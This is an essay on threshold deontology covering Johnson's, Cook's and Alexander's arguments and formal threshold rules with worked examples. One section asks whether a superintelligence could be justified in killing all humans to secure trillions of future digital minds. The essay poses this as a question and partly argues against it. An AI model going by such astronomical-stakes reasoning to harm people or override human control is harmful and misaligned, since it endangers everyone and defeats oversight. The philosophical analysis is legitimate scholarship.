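# Threshold deontology and astronomical stakes: whether enough future minds could justify harming humans

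## Constraints, thresholds and catastrophe cases

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that certain ways of treating people are wrong, even when they would do more good than harm, unless the alternative is a catastrophe. Past that threshold, harming people in these ways may be permissible.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, introduces threshold deontology with two imaginary cases. Leona is a surgeon with five patients who will each die without an organ transplant. A healthy patient, in for a routine check-up, has organs that would suit all five. Janik discovers that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone living between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only by reaching a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, and he cannot get it out without killing that person. Threshold deontology tries to defend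 the judgement that Leona may not kill one person to save five, but Janik may kill one to save millions.

Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, have no principled reason to treat the two cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient if nothing else important depends on the choice. Some consequentialists avoid this conclusion by assessing general rules instead of single acts, since a rule that let surgeons kill their patients would have terrible effects. But then the wrong done to the patient depends on how such a rule would affect everyone else.

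Deontologists think that the healthy patient has a more direct complaint. They believe in constraints, which are moral prohibitions on treating someone in a certain way, such as killing them, even when doing so would have the better outcome. A constraint holds even when breaking it would lead to fewer acts of the kind it forbids. If a villain threatens to murder five people unless you murder one, a constraint against murder implies that you should refuse. As Nagel (1972) explained in *War and Massacre*, the prohibition requires each person never to commit murder, not to minimize the total number of murders.

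Constraints therefore depend on a difference between doing harm and allowing it. If Leona leaves the healthy patient alone, five people die, but she has not killed them. Johnson cites one account of why that should matter, from the philosopher Philippa Foot. On her account, someone who kills starts a harmful sequence of events, whereas someone who fails to help lets an existing sequence continue, and people's rights against interference are more important than their rights to goods or services. Critics find the distinction much too convenient. A person who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle has only allowed a death, yet it is hard to believe that this person is much better than a killer. A deontologist can concede that the passer-by acts terribly and still make the weaker claim that killing is in general harder to justify than letting die, so that five deaths allowed do not automatically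 outweigh one death inflicted.

Besides the numbers, Johnson's two cases differ in whether the victim is used as a means. Many deontologists think the wrong lies in using a person this way without that person's consent, and Leona uses her patient, whose organs save the five. Janik's bystander is more an obstacle than a tool, since Janik would have saved the same millions more easily if the detonator had been lying in a drawer. A deontologist who cared only about using people might therefore let Janik act without appealing to a threshold. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Stanford encyclopedia's stock example, in which someone must torture an innocent person or else ten, a thousand or a million others will die because of a hidden nuclear device. The victim there is used as a means, so the example isolates the question of whether the numbers can justify the harm.

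### Two answers to catastrophe

Absolutists say that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) gives the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally forbidden all intentional killing of innocent people. Kant endorsed the maxim that justice should be done even if the world perishes. As Nagel pointed out, absolutists can still try to do as much good as possible by any means the prohibitions allow. But Janik has no permitted way to save the seaboard, so on this view he must let it burn.

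Cook (2017), in a thesis defending the moderate alternative, says that perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolutism is that it allows a moral catastrophe whenever breaking a constraint is the one sure way to prevent it. Threshold deontologists, also called moderate deontologists, differ from absolutists only in holding that constraints stop binding when the consequences of keeping them are bad enough. In the torture case, if the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, it is wrong to torture the innocent person to save two others but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Whether the threshold is met depends on the stakes, meaning the difference in value between the outcomes of the available acts.

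Philosophers have proposed other responses. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral agent would not even consider breaking such a norm to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought that morality does not apply to such situations, but expected that people in them would do what they had to, including torture. Others call the act wrong but praise the agent for it, or say that morality forbids the act while reason, all things considered, recommends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards all of these as evasions, which seems right. Janik wants to know what to do, and a theory that gives him no answer, or that calls the act wrong and then praises him for it, is not a real alternative to the other two.

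### Infringing and violating

Threshold deontologists want to say that if Janik may kill the bystander, the constraint still applies to him and he rightly acts against it, rather than that it no longer applies. The vocabulary for this comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1977 article *Some Ruminations on Rights*, which discusses a much milder case. A child will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town and can't be contacted. Thomson assumed that passers-by may break the box open and give the child the drug.

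She then argued that the rescuers infringe your property rights but do not violate them. To infringe a right is to act against it, rightly or wrongly, and to violate it is to infringe it wrongly. One could say instead that the rescuers violated your rights but have an excuse. Excuses, though, usually involve something like rage or panic, and these rescuers may have acted calmly after weighing everything up. If instead you never had a right that covered this situation, only a right that people keep out of your box when no child's life depends on it, it is puzzling that the rescuers owe you anything afterwards. Thomson thought it clear that they must at least offer to pay towards the box and the drug.

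Thomson (1990) used the distinction again in *The Realm of Rights*, with the example of a father who cuts across a neighbour's land to get his sick child to hospital and ruins plants on which the neighbour's livelihood depends. She found the same pattern in a 1910 American court case. A shipowner had kept his ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court held that he had acted prudently but still had to pay for the damage.

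Johnson applies the terms "infringement" and "violation" to constraints in general. Absolutists think every infringement of a constraint is a violation, while threshold deontologists think some are not and must explain which ones and why.

The drug box supports the distinction well, but Janik's case supports it less well. Thomson's evidence that a right survives being overridden is that its holder is still owed compensation, and Janik cannot compensate the bystander. Johnson instead points to the kind of remorse Janik ought to feel. Thomson's own article raises a further difficulty, because she noticed that the rescue becomes more suspect if the owner is reached by telephone and refuses, and most bystanders would presumably refuse too.

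### Thresholds on prerogatives

Thresholds can also apply to prerogatives, the permissions most deontologists believe we have to favour our own lives, projects and families over the general good. For example, a parent may save her own child rather than two strangers' children. These permissions may no longer hold when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a threshold on prerogatives just as plausible as one on constraints, although philosophers have discussed it far less.

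Claudia, another of Johnson's characters, is a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people from certain death by giving a million dollars to a very efficient charity. The gift would barely reduce her fortune. Suppose she is ordinarily free to spend her money as she likes. When 10,000 lives depend on the gift, she may well lose that freedom and have a duty to give.

When the stakes cross the threshold on a prerogative, an agent must make a sacrifice she was previously free to refuse, whereas crossing the threshold on a constraint permits her to impose a sacrifice on someone else. A person could consistently accept the first threshold and reject the second, holding that a great enough good can oblige people to give up their money, their plans and conceivably their lives, but that no good, however great, entitles anyone to take those things by force. So an argument that humans ought to make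 sacrifices for future minds does not establish that anyone may force those sacrifices on them.

### How the view took shape

Threshold deontology is older than its name, and the writers cited for it were more hesitant than the citations suggest. Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War, with Hiroshima and the area bombing of German and Japanese cities in mind. He defended absolutism but conceded that one should keep to its restrictions only until the case for breaking them becomes "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". That sets two conditions, size and certainty, and thought experiments like Janik's meet the second by stipulation.

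Even in the extreme case, Nagel wrote, breaking the restriction "does not become all right". He suspected that a person can end up in what he called a moral blind alley, where every available course is wrong. In Thomson's terms, Nagel's agent, unlike a threshold deontologist's, commits a violation whatever he does. Nagel also feared that once people start calculating, speculation about the future of freedom, peace and prosperity will be enough to ease their consciences about the dead.

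The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether these constraints are absolute or may be overridden to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, read the footnote as acknowledging a moral permission, but its wording, which Thomson quoted in 1977, does not support that reading. Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

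Nozick was more willing to take a position on animals. He asked whether one might spare 10,000 animals excruciating suffering by causing slight discomfort to a person who had nothing to do with it, and he seemed inclined to say yes. Thomson replied that one cow in agony is enough to justify pinching somebody. Nonhuman beneficiaries have thus been part of this debate almost from the start, though the harm to the human in these examples is slight.

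In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson examined what she called the Tradeoff Idea. Under this idea, one may infringe a claim (her word for a right that someone else act or refrain in a certain way) if and only if infringing it would be sufficiently much better for those who gain than respecting it would be for the claim's holder. She thought it permissible to kick a man in the shin, leaving a bruise, if that would save four lives. But a net gain of four lives does not permit a surgeon to cut up a healthy man for his organs, because his claim not to be killed is far more stringent. Thomson allowed that perhaps no gain, however large, would permit this, so she left open whether the right not to be killed can ever be overridden by a greater good.

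The legal philosopher Michael Moore was less guarded in *Placing Blame* (1997). Discussing interrogators of Israel's General Security Service, he argued that torturing an innocent person could be justified, but only above a very high threshold. He thought that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it, and below it he would ban torture as strictly as an absolutist. In 1998 Shelly Kagan called the general position moderate deontology, and two years later Larry Alexander attacked it in "Deontology at the Threshold". Moore and Alexander wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology together, which may be why it both explains the view and lists its difficulties.

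### From one life to all of them

Moore's reassurance depends on the threshold being far higher than the stakes people actually face. Philosophers chose their numbers by thinking of human disasters that might kill a thousand people, a million, or the population of a coast. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, might face choices with much larger stakes. It might be able to create or protect digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may matter morally if they are conscious or have interests. Some estimates of how many minds could exist in the future reach trillions of trillions or more.

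Suppose that such a system could secure that future only by killing all of the roughly eight billion humans now alive. If that future held a trillion trillion minds, there would be more than a hundred trillion for each human killed, whereas Janik saves only millions for his one bystander.

The two cases differ in more than scale. The people Janik saves already exist, are as human as the bystander, and will die if he does nothing, whereas many of the digital minds would not exist at all unless the system went ahead. Janik also prevents a catastrophe by breaking the constraint, and doing so kills one person. Here, breaking the constraint would itself kill more people than any disaster in history. Still, someone who lets Janik act has already granted that a large enough good can justify killing the innocent. Does that person also have to grant that a superintelligence could be justified in killing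 everyone?

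## Whether a constraint that can be overridden is still a constraint

People who think Janik may kill the bystander usually don't want to permit every killing that does more good than harm, and they rely on constraints to determine which killings are permitted. Several philosophers have argued that a constraint with a threshold is not a constraint, and that anyone who accepts one has therefore already moved to a different moral theory.

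### The charge of collapse

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argued that a deontology "conceptually needs to be overriding". In his example, the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a major city is to punish an innocent person. He granted that punishing the person might be right, but thought nobody could decide to do so as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice. In his view, someone who approves of the punishment is acting on a concern for consequences and should admit to being a pluralist, who believes in two kinds of moral consideration and sometimes lets one prevail, sometimes the other.

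This objection is mostly about mislabelling. Smilansky thought ordinary morality was pluralist too, and a pluralist can still say that Leona must not operate and that Janik may act.

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, raised a more damaging objection about how the theory treats the victim. Deontologists say that people are not resources for others to use. But in a line that Johnson quotes, Alexander wrote that threshold deontology "treats those whose sacrifice can save the endangered as expendable resources" once enough lives are at risk. If the threshold is a thousand lives, a bystander may not be killed to save 999 people but may be killed to save slightly more. Moving the threshold would not answer the objection, because it would still not explain how any number of other people could change the bystander's moral standing.

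A more formal version of the worry comes from the economist Amartya Sen and concerns sliding thresholds, which rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. A view of this kind may permit exactly the same acts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent herself does, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy qualifies this with "perhaps".

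A simple case shows how. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save more than 1,000 others, and break someone's arm only to prevent more than 1,000 broken arms. Now take a consequentialist who adds up harms in the usual way, except that she multiplies any harm she inflicts by 1,000. She counts killing one person as 1,000 deaths, so she too will kill only to save more than 1,000. If h is the harm the agent would inflict and H is the harm she would prevent, both views let her act just when H > 1,000h. The threshold slides because the right-hand side grows with h. (A fixed threshold, which sets one level of stakes for every constraint, does not fit the formula.)

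The weighted view does not fully match threshold deontology. Suppose a woman will murder two people next week unless she murders one person today. The multiplier applies equally to all three deaths, so the weighted view recommends the murder today. A constraint against murder forbids it, since two lives are far below the threshold. The consequentialist can restore the match by giving still more weight to what the agent does now, but each such change makes the theory look more like the deontology it was meant to replace.

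Even a perfect match would not settle which theory explains the verdicts. Nicholas Denyer tried to argue for a collapse in the opposite direction, by showing that utilitarianism, the consequentialist theory that tells people to maximize welfare, contains constraints. He imagined spending a weekend doing as much good as he could while a dozen neighbours pottered in their gardens, each doing less good than they might. If he tied them all up, they could do nothing better than keep breathing, so only he would fail to maximize welfare. Utilitarians would tell him to leave the neighbours alone, even though that means twelve such failures instead of one. Nelson (2022), in *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints*, replied that utilitarians want the best possible future and have never cared about minimizing the number of these failures. Their advice looks like a constraint, but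 they have a different kind of reason for it. A threshold deontologist can say much the same about Sen's result.

### Cook's reply to Smilansky

Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, replied that Smilansky had misjudged how much weight moderate deontology gives to constraints relative to consequences. Cook argued that thresholds are so high that moderates and absolutists agree about nearly every real decision. If fifty deaths must be at stake to override the constraint against killing one person, a figure Cook borrowed from Nagel, then constraints outweigh consequences by about fifty to one. Cook conceded that a theorist who preferred a ratio of 70 to 30 would have trouble calling herself a deontologist, and that a view with very low thresholds might simply be pluralism.

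Cook also argued that constraints come first in the order of explanation. Moore had compared a threshold to the top of a dam, an image he credited to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The water behind the dam rises without effect until it spills over. The height of a real dam depends largely on the water it has to hold, but Cook thought the height of a moral threshold depends on how stringent the constraint is. He thought one has to settle how stringent it is before asking which consequences could override it.

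The argument from proportions assumes an agent who seldom faces a catastrophe. With a threshold of fifty to one, an agent whose every major choice affected trillions of lives would cross the threshold nearly all the time, and its conduct would be hard to distinguish from a consequentialist's. Cook did say that the primacy of constraints is more than a matter of frequency. For such an agent, that primacy could not rest on frequency, because constraints would rarely decide its major choices.

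Cook's better argument is that infringing a constraint is always wrong to some degree, even past the threshold, while letting bad things happen is wrong only past the threshold. Suppose a criminal will murder two people unless you murder one. If you refuse, Cook held, you have done nothing wrong in any respect, and the criminal is to blame for the two deaths. If you punish an innocent person to save a city, you act rightly all things considered, but you still wrong that person and may owe amends. Cook gave Alexander the same answer. A person whom others rightly use does not become a mere resource, because using him is still wrong to some degree.

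One might ask why allowing forty-nine deaths involves no wrong at all when allowing a few more would involve one. Cook replied that the theory is deontological at its core, so consequences matter in this way only past the threshold, but this comes close to restating the view.

### Johnson's defence

Johnson found Cook's case compelling but thought he had not explained how a moderate constraint works or why a deontologist would want one. She first asks what remains of the constraint when Janik is permitted to infringe it. In her version, the bomb threatens 10,001 people, so killing the bystander saves a net 10,000 lives, the same number Claudia saves with her million dollars. Suppose morality requires both of them to act. We admire Claudia if she is thrilled and gives the money proudly and without hesitation, but we worry about Janik's character if he kills the bystander in the same spirit.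 We expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and to commemorate the person he killed.

It is hard to say what Janik should feel. Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own, which is heavier than a spectator's regret because he was the one driving. That does not fit Janik, who chose to kill. Ordinary remorse does not fit either, since it suggests that Janik should have acted differently.

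Johnson therefore takes up the idea of tragic remorse from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze, who applied it to cases such as a prime minister who wholeheartedly opposes torture but uses it to stop a ticking bomb. Tragic remorse combines guilt and shame with pride and anguish. It often calls for reparations, but the person who feels it does not think she should have acted differently. De Wijze thought such people do wrong in order to do right. Johnson thinks Janik does nothing wrong, but he compromises another person's dignity, and tragic remorse is the fitting response. She takes the fact that remorse is fitting as the sign that the constraint still applies to him.

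Consequentialists can explain our reaction to a cheerful Janik by the danger that people who enjoy killing pose at other times. Johnson allows that they might be able to capture the same results. Her account also gives the bystander less protection than the word "constraint" suggests. She says that tragic remorse does not affect which act Janik should choose, and that killing remains his duty even if he cannot feel what he should. Past the threshold, then, the constraint bears on how Janik regards the killing and what he does afterwards. Alexander could reply that this still treats the bystander as an expendable resource, even if people mourn the death.

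The other half of Johnson's defence argues that deontologists have a reason of their own to accept thresholds. She doubts that it is enough to say that concern for dignity creates constraints and concern for human welfare limits them. That explanation puts welfare on the same footing as dignity, which many deontologists would resist, and makes it hard to explain why the threshold is more than the point where welfare outweighs dignity. It also seems to call for remorse where remorse is not appropriate. If the only way to save two dying people were to brutally murder a third, and dignity and welfare were simply weighed against each other, anyone who refused would have sacrificed welfare and should feel something like tragic remorse. It seems appropriate for that person to feel sad, but not responsible.

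So Johnson tries to derive the threshold from dignity alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people the bomb threatens have dignity, just as the bystander does.
2. Respect for someone's dignity involves more than not killing, robbing or deceiving that person, which one could largely manage by keeping away. It also involves acknowledgment, which means including people in one's deliberations when one's acts or omissions will affect them.
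3. Someone truly figures in an agent's deliberations only if there is some situation in which that person's fate would change the result.
4. For an absolutist, no number of lives could ever change the result once saving them requires killing an innocent person.
5. So absolutists fail to acknowledge the people they let die, and respect requires a threshold.

Acknowledgment does not oblige Leona to operate, because Johnson keeps the distinction between doing and allowing harm. An agent must be prepared to allow a great deal of harm before she seriously considers inflicting any. Johnson also explains this through two aspects of a person's status. People are inviolable, in the philosopher Frances Kamm's term, to the extent that others may not harm them, and unignorable, in Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's, to the extent that others may not allow harm to come to them. A threshold makes everyone a little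 less inviolable and a little more unignorable. Johnson does not try to say where the threshold lies, and doubts that any foundational theory could.

### Whether respect requires a threshold

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and absolutists have a good answer to it. Johnson accepts that an absolutist Janik could think about the 10,001 and feel tragic remorse as he lets them die, but she finds something insincere in the claim that they were ever part of his deliberations. Her premise, though, asks only for some situation in which their fate would change what he does. There are many, because their fate can affect any of his choices except whether to kill an innocent person. If the detonator were lying in a drawer, he would run to get it. If he could save them by ruining himself, he might have to.

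A doctor whose patient needs a new heart may search day and night for a donor but would never kill anyone to get one. It would be strange to say she fails to acknowledge the patient. To rule out absolutism, Johnson needs the stronger claim that people's fates must be able to determine even whether someone infringes the constraint against killing. Absolutists deny exactly this, so the argument shows that thresholds are compatible with respect for everyone, but not that respect requires them.

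The premise ought to apply to victims as well as beneficiaries. Below the threshold, the bystander's life determines what Janik does. If an agent only faced stakes far above the threshold, the bystander's life would never change what it did. The agent could still satisfy the premise, because it would spare the bystander in some imaginary case where less was at stake, but that would not be worth much to him.

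### The case for absolutism

Denyer defined absolutism as the idea that certain descriptions, such as "dismembering a baby", make any act that fits them wrong, even if "saving a life" describes the same act. An absolutist therefore never weighs the good consequences of such an act against its wrongness. Kant, who held that justice should be done even if the world perishes, contrasted dignity with price. We can exchange a thing that has a price for something of equal worth, but nothing is equivalent to a person, not even a million other people, each with a dignity of their own.

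Critics such as Philip Pettit say that constraints make moral theory needlessly complicated. Consequentialists respond to value only by producing as much of it as possible. Believers in constraints also want to honour some values, for instance by refusing to kill even when killing would leave more people alive. Nelson, who is sympathetic to absolutism, answers that a good theory need only avoid unnecessary complexity, and that a theory without constraints has to drop some important moral judgements or leave them unexplained. Threshold deontologists can give the same answer, but their theory is less simple than absolutism because it needs a further rule for when saving others takes priority over honouring a life.

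Elizabeth Anscombe objected to the weighing itself. In 1958 she wrote of someone who thinks, in advance, that whether to procure the judicial execution of an innocent person might be an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." Her response has more to it than the evasion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees in it. We would not trust a judge who kept in mind how many lives would persuade him to hang an innocent defendant, even if the number were enormous. That distrust gives judges a reason not to dwell on such numbers, but a case like that of Smilansky's terrorists could still arise.

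*Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, summarizes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account of several ways to understand a moral absolute. One is that immoral methods taint the goods they secure. This is somewhat plausible when the good is a victory or a prosperous future. It is much less plausible for the 10,001, who did nothing wrong and whose lives are surely worth no less because of how Janik saved them.

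Another is to treat moral rules like the rules of a game, which hold regardless of the players' goals. A chess player may not move her rook diagonally, even to escape checkmate. But people can stop playing chess, and Janik may wonder why he should keep following moral rules while a city burns. Waldron also included threshold deontology in his list, as the view that some rules are nearly absolute, and admitted that there are no easy answers. He and Moore later discussed it in the *Threshold Deontology Debate* (2021) at Albright College.

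Waldron has argued that some moral principles are absolute, and he strongly criticized philosophers who condoned torture after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Mendus (2012) objected in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington* that his arguments either depend on religious conviction or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best effects. If they support only rule utilitarianism, his ban on torture has a hidden threshold, since it would lapse if keeping the rule did more harm than good.

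Williams's view that such cases lie beyond morality, and even beyond reason, is attractive in one respect, because it gives Janik no permission he could cite to the bystander as a justification. The view may suit someone who has thirty seconds to decide what to do about a bomb. But it doesn't suit an agent who has years to plan a killing and compare the alternatives, because he is already deliberating and needs to know which considerations count.

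### What can meet a threshold

Johnson's two ways of justifying thresholds, from welfare and from respect, have different implications for who or what can justify harming someone. If concern for welfare limits constraints, anything that makes lives go better can in principle help to meet a threshold, whoever enjoys it and however small each share is. A threshold deontologist can restrict which benefits count. Alexander described Moore's version as applying especially to averting horrible consequences, as opposed to making people very well off. But a threshold deontologist who excludes a kind of benefit has to explain why it doesn't count.

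If the threshold comes from respect, only individuals we owe respect can count toward it. Johnson accepts the awkward result that it might be wrong to break someone's little finger even to prevent the loss of an entire tree species, because trees have no dignity. The loss would count only through its effects on people and other sentient beings.

Johnson does not want to exclude animals. Respect for rational agency, which forbids interfering with people's choices, does not cover them. But deontologists think we also owe respect to young children and people with dementia, and Johnson suggests that this is partly respect for sentience, the capacity to feel. Animals would then deserve the same respect as humans to the extent that they resemble humans. Saving a group of animals might justify breaking someone's finger, though she says this claim needs much more defense.

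By the same reasoning, digital minds that could feel or reason might help to meet a threshold based on respect, whatever they run on. A large quantity of happiness would not be enough, because the threshold requires individuals whom an agent would fail to acknowledge if it left them out of its deliberations. Johnson's examples all concern individuals who already exist.

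## Forms a threshold can take

Philosophers usually describe a threshold as a number of lives, such as the 1,000 that might justify killing one bystander. People who agree on that number can still disagree about the threshold for killing more than one person. Killing ten people might also require that 1,000 lives be at stake, or it might require 10,000, or far more.

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010) proposed writing thresholds as mathematical functions. They wanted to add moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis, which evaluates laws and policies by their total gains and losses. On their proposal, an act that infringes a constraint is permissible only if it does enough good to meet a threshold function. They applied the idea to counter-terrorism, free speech, discrimination, contract law and paternalism.

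### Five rules

Let H be the harm an agent inflicts by infringing a constraint (written h in the comparison with Sen's weighted view), and let B be the harm she prevents, or the good she does, for everyone else. A threshold sets how large B must be, for a given H, to justify the infringement.

The simplest rule sets a fixed threshold, T. The agent may act once the benefit, B, reaches that level (B ≥ T), whatever harm she must do to her victims.

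A ratio threshold, B ≥ kH, instead requires at least k units of benefit for each unit of harm. Sen compared this sliding threshold to a weighted consequentialism.

One can combine the two as B ≥ T + kH. The agent then needs a benefit of at least T before she may infringe any constraint, plus k more for each unit of harm.

The ratio could also vary with the right at issue, giving B ≥ kᵣH, where r is the right. This would allow for the fact that two acts can do the same harm and still seem very different. Leona would kill one patient to save five. In another standard case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. B is five lives and H is one death in both cases, yet most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley. A threshold deontologist could set kᵣ at 1,000 for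 cutting up a patient and at five or less for redirecting a trolley. Some deontologists would say that redirecting an existing threat infringes no constraint, so it needs no threshold. Thomson's Tradeoff Idea has roughly this form, since the gain it requires depends on how stringent the claim is.

Finally, the required benefit B can rise faster than the harm H, as in B ≥ kH². Doubling the harm then quadruples the benefit needed to justify it.

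### Killing 1, 10 or 1,000 people to save 5,000

Suppose T and k are both 1,000 and each death counts as one unit. In three separate cases, 5,000 people will die unless the agent kills one, ten or 1,000 people who would otherwise live. The table shows how many lives must be at stake under each rule, and whether 5,000 is enough.

| Rule | Killing 1 | Killing 10 | Killing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, B ≥ T | 1,000: enough | 1,000: enough | 1,000: enough |
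| Ratio, B ≥ kH | 1,000: enough | 10,000: not enough | 1,000,000: not enough |
| Combined, B ≥ T + kH | 2,000: enough | 11,000: not enough | 1,001,000: not enough |
| Ratio varying with the right, kᵣ = 1,000 for killing | 1,000: enough | 10,000: not enough | 1,000,000: not enough |
| Squared, B ≥ kH² | 1,000: enough | 100,000: not enough | 1,000,000,000: not enough |

All the rules let the agent kill one person, but only the fixed level lets her kill ten or 1,000. The combined rule and the plain ratio give the same verdicts here, though they would give different ones if one killing saved 1,500 people. The varying ratio differs from the plain one only when the agent does something other than kill in the ordinary way. If kᵣ is five for redirecting a threat, she may divert a disaster from 5,000 people onto 1,000, because 5,000 is five times 1,000.

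As written, the fixed level would even let her kill 6,000 people to save 5,000, because it leaves out H. The obvious fix is to require a net gain, B − H ≥ T. But then she may kill 4,000 people to save 5,000, for a net gain of 1,000, and may not kill one person to save 1,000, for a net gain of 999. It is hard to see how respect for the victims could explain both verdicts, since each victim after the first needs almost no justification of their own.

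Another problem with a fixed level is that it is too high for minor harms. If T is 1,000 lives for every constraint, nobody may break a stranger's arm to save 900 people. The combined rule has the same problem. If a broken arm is a hundredth as bad as a death, the combined rule requires saving 1,010 lives to justify breaking an arm, whereas the plain ratio requires saving ten.

The rules also differ in whether it matters how an agent groups her acts. A fixed level forbids each of ten separate rescues that kill one person to save 500, but it permits a single plan that kills ten people to save 5,000. The squared rule permits each of ten separate rescues that kill one person to save 1,000, but it forbids a single plan comprising all ten, because killing ten people would require saving 100,000 lives and the plan saves only 10,000. An agent could therefore get around the constraint by bundling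 her killings under the fixed level or splitting them up under the squared rule. Under a plain ratio, she would gain nothing by regrouping identical rescues.

Under the squared rule, killing the first person requires 1,000 lives and adding a tenth victim requires another 19,000. The tenth victim presumably has the same right not to be killed as the first, though some people may think a massacre is worse than the same number of separate murders. One could instead square the harm to each victim before adding the results. Killing ten people would then require 10,000 lives, as under the plain ratio, but the threshold would still rise steeply with the severity of the harm to each person. An agent could break one arm to prevent ten broken arms, whereas the plain ratio would require her to prevent 1,000.

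Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, an article on Zamir and Medina's book, objected that a constant ratio is too strict when the stakes are very high. We might feel that killing ten innocents is justified only if it saves 10,000 people. That ratio, 1,000 to one, would forbid dropping an atomic bomb that killed ten million innocents and saved the human race of seven billion, since the bomb would save only about 700 people for each one it killed. Wonnell thought no linear rule could handle both cases. The squared rule would do far worse, requiring the bomb to save a hundred thousand trillion lives.

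But the example does less damage to the ratio than it seems to, because the ten million will die with the rest of humanity if no one drops the bomb. The bomb only makes them die sooner. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, some deontologists do not count hastening an imminent death as causing it. Those who do count it could still say that taking a few days or weeks from a person's life does less harm than taking decades. H would then be well below ten million, and a ratio of 1,000 might permit the bomb.

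Wonnell also doubted that mathematical functions are the right way to think about the limits of constraints, since our moral judgements can jump abruptly and following a rule is supposed to feel different from calculating. He worried about political abuse too, because officials would have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it gives way. The more complicated rules make this worse. Under a varying ratio, an official who wanted to justify an atrocity could argue for a lower k or describe the act as infringing a less stringent right.

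### What counts as a benefit

Each of these rules also depends on what counts toward B. Suppose that preventing a headache does one ten-millionth as much good as preventing a death. If someone could prevent ten billion headaches by killing one person, B would be 1,000, and the plain ratio would permit the killing. Most people would find this killing much harder to accept than what Janik does. Raising k would only raise the number of headaches required.

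One response is to exclude certain kinds of benefit. Moore's emphasis on averting horrible consequences suggests this approach. Zamir and Medina discuss giving lives lexical priority over money, so that any difference in lives takes precedence over any difference in wealth, and no sum of money could justify a killing. In their chapter on free speech, they also treat harms that are small, unlikely or far in the future separately. If a threshold function excludes some kind of harm altogether, preventing any number of such harms does not help meet the threshold.

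A more flexible restriction could include a person's gain in B only if it is at least some fraction c of the victim's loss. If c is one tenth, saving someone's life would count towards justifying a killing, and perhaps so would saving someone from paralysis, but curing a headache would not. Curing headaches might still help to justify pinching someone. The total of the qualifying gains would then have to meet the threshold. This rule closely resembles limited aggregation, which Liao and Lim, in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (2024), discuss for competing moral claims in general. Samantha Brennan, another moderate deontologist, discusses which benefits count in *Thresholds for Rights* (1995).

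The Tradeoff Idea can be read in a far more restrictive way, which compares the victim's loss with each person's gain separately rather than with everyone's gains added together. If a surgeon kills one man to save five others, the five together gain five times what the victim loses. But each of them gains only one life, so no individual gains more than the victim loses.

If gains count only one at a time, the number of people saved makes no difference, whether it is a few more patients or the millions in Janik's case. Kicking a man in the shin to save four lives is still permissible, because each of the four gains a life and he gets only a bruise. This interpretation fits Thomson's suspicion that perhaps no gain, however large, could justify cutting up the healthy man. But it means that saving ordinary human lives could never meet a threshold for killing, however many were saved. Anyone who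 thinks Janik may kill the bystander because millions of lives are at stake has to let some gains add up across people.

### Choosing among harms past the threshold

Once a threshold is met, the agent may still have several ways to prevent the catastrophe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how she should choose among them. She might simply maximize good consequences, keep giving extra weight to the harm she inflicts, or follow some other rule, such as choosing the least infringement that averts the catastrophe.

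These can lead to very different acts. Suppose the threshold is a fixed level of 1,000 lives, and a bomb will kill 5,000 people unless Janik intervenes. He can:

- kill one person and save 4,500;
- kill ten and save 4,800;
- kill 100 and save all 5,000.

If he maximizes, he kills 100 people, because then only 100 die, compared with 210 if he kills ten and 501 if he kills one. If he counts each death he inflicts as ten deaths, he kills ten people, for a weighted total of 300, compared with 510 if he kills one and 1,000 if he kills 100. If he looks for the least infringement that averts the catastrophe, he kills one person. That leaves 500 people to die, which is terrible but below the threshold.

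Plain maximizing is the natural reading of the claim that consequentialism takes over once the stakes are high enough, but it fits badly with the idea that the constraint still applies past the threshold. If Janik kills 100 people instead of one, he kills 99 more in order to save 500 more. If only those 500 lives had been at stake, saving them would not have justified killing even one person. The maximizer in effect justifies the 99 extra killings by counting the first 4,500 lives, which those killings do nothing to save.

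Weighted summing avoids the sudden change from strict protection to none if the weight stays high. With a weight of 1,000, Janik would kill only one person. But if he lowers the weight to ten once the stakes reach the threshold, he needs a reason why his victims' deaths should matter a hundred times less than before.

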